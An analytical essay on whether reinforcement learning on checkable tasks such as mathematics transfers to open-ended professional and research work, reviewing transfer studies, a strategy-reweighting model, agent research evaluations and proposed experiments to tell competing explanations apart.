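The models in these tests were trained on many kinds of tasks, so their strengths and weaknesses can't be traced to the checkable ones. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training a model on mathematics alone and testing it on other tasks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math problems, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The model improved on all twelve of their tests. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% in coding, from 10.7% to 65.4% in planning, and from 69.2% to 70.0% in following instructions.

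Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier project, and did the same with Google's Gemma-3-12B. The results were much less consistent:

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
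| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on mathematics improved Qwen's planning but worsened its tool use. It had the opposite effects on Gemma, and both models became worse at following instructions. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its planning score further, to 72.1%, but lowered its instruction-following score to 56.7%.

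The two studies also report very different planning scores for Qwen before training, 10.7% in the first and 54.3% in the second. The trained versions scored almost the same, 65.4% and 66.1%. The gain from training on mathematics is therefore either 55 points or 12, depending on how the researchers tested the untrained model. Perhaps the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the expected form in the first study. If so, much of the 55-point gain came from learning to format answers rather than learning to plan.

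Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified model in which the policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training problem *x*, the effect on a new problem *x*′ is

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

Here *z* is a strategy, π₀ and πₜ give its probability before and after training, and *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model. A strategy that becomes more common on the training problem also becomes more common on similar problems, whether or not it works there.

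Suppose a model can either calculate from the facts it has or ask for missing ones, and training on mathematics raises its probability of calculating from 50% to 90%. Suppose also that before training, it asked for missing facts in 60% of customer requests of a certain kind. After training, that share falls to 33% if *c* is 0.5 and to 14% if *c* is 1. The change is harmful if the model needs the missing facts to handle the request, and helpful if calculating is enough.

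Training reduced the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question from 3.24 to 2.66, across 240 questions. The research agents similarly settled on an approach too early, but nobody has tested whether training on checkable tasks caused that behaviour. But training also made some rare strategies more common. On a difficult puzzle called BoxNet, the share of problems Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

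Almost all the tests in both studies can be marked with an answer key or a program, so the studies mostly show how well skill carries over from one checkable task to another. The evidence about writing is weaker. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics with models trained on chat prompts using a learned reward. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in conversation and creative writing. One of the best mathematics models improved after the same chat training but still scored lower. AI judges graded these benchmarks, which favours models trained on a learned reward. The models also differed in other ways.

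The closest evidence for professional work comes from a company with a product to promote. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations raised an existing model's score on six benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points. This suggests the model could still gain from direct training on such work. But the company's main comparison is with the model before this training, and extra training on checkable office tasks might have helped as much. None of these studies included the most direct test of transfer, in which blinded experts would grade long reports a model wrote before and after training only on checkable tasks.

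### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". For open-ended tasks, they cite the two rejected papers, from the study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead. One round of tests can show a gap but not whether it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

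Expert grading on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index showed that performance on open-ended work has also been rising. The chasm between the two could still be growing if performance on checkable work has risen faster, but there is no common scale for comparing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a few more acceptable freelance projects. Narayanan has separately acknowledged that agents might soon overcome their limits in creativity and judgment.

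The research agents ran on models released well before the proofs, but newer models have also fallen short on some open-ended work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the rubrics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. A gap therefore remained in the month of the proofs, at least for publicly available models.

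### Telling the explanations apart

Even a real and growing chasm wouldn't show that weak rewards caused it. Models may also get too few attempts at open-ended work, as Patel argues, or such work may be harder to measure, so that models look worse at it than they are. These explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run now:

| Experiment | If rewards are too weak | If attempts are too few | If measurement is misleading |
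|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the same open-ended tasks with a better judge | Expert ratings rise a lot | Ratings rise a little | Ratings rise a little |
| Train on research problems with exact scores, with many cheap attempts or a few expensive ones | Little difference | Cheap attempts help much more | Little difference |
| Have experts grade unlabelled work by AI and by people with the same time and budget | AI does clearly worse | AI does clearly worse | AI does about as well |

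Meta's experiment with sections of scientific papers resembles the better-judge test. Models can easily attempt a missing abstract or introduction thousands of times, so a shortage of attempts shouldn't limit them. The model's writing seemed to improve after training on corrected rubrics, which fits the view that weak rewards were the problem. But the experiment had no comparison model trained on ordinary rubrics, so it doesn't show that the corrections caused any improvement.

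Epoch AI's result fits better with a shortage of attempts, because the agents had a numerical score and still failed. A follow-up could use the same kind of problem with models so small that each experiment takes a minute. If agents then invented methods as good as the human ones, too few experiments would have been the main obstacle. If they still copied old methods and reran them hoping for a lucky score, more attempts would not be enough.

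The rejected papers are harder to explain. The agents left much of their budget unused, so they didn't run out of attempts during the project. But they may have had too little practice in training, if developers rarely train models on projects that last for days. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudged their time because they learned from records of human work, and a person can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. To test whether more practice would help, a developer could train an agent on many simulated projects that last several days and have exact scores, then give it the open-ended questions. If it paced itself better but still chose weak experiments, it would need a reward for judgment as well as practice.

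Differences in reporting could make the gap look larger than it is. People hear about the conjectures that AI proves but seldom about those it tries and fails to prove, whereas Kirgis and colleagues reported both of their main runs. They make a similar complaint about AI-written papers that pass peer review, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. A fair comparison would fix a list of open conjectures and a list of research questions in advance, and count every failure on both.

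The choice of threshold matters too. On Epoch AI's office tasks, leading models earned about two-thirds of the available marks, yet the next month's models all fell short of the standard for an employee. The gap looks modest if only the marks are reported and total if only the standard is. The standard is the closer comparison to a Lean proof, which fails completely if one step is invalid, but it can hide steady progress. METR's evaluators face a related problem even within AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

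Nobody has yet given capable researchers who are new to the two NeurIPS questions the same six days and budget as the agents. The original papers took months, and conference review is strict and inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. If human papers written in six days also scored 1 or 2 out of 6, the agents' grades would mostly reflect the deadline. A score of 4 would show that people can do in six days what the agents could not, and it would be worth testing whether a better reward could teach agents to do it.
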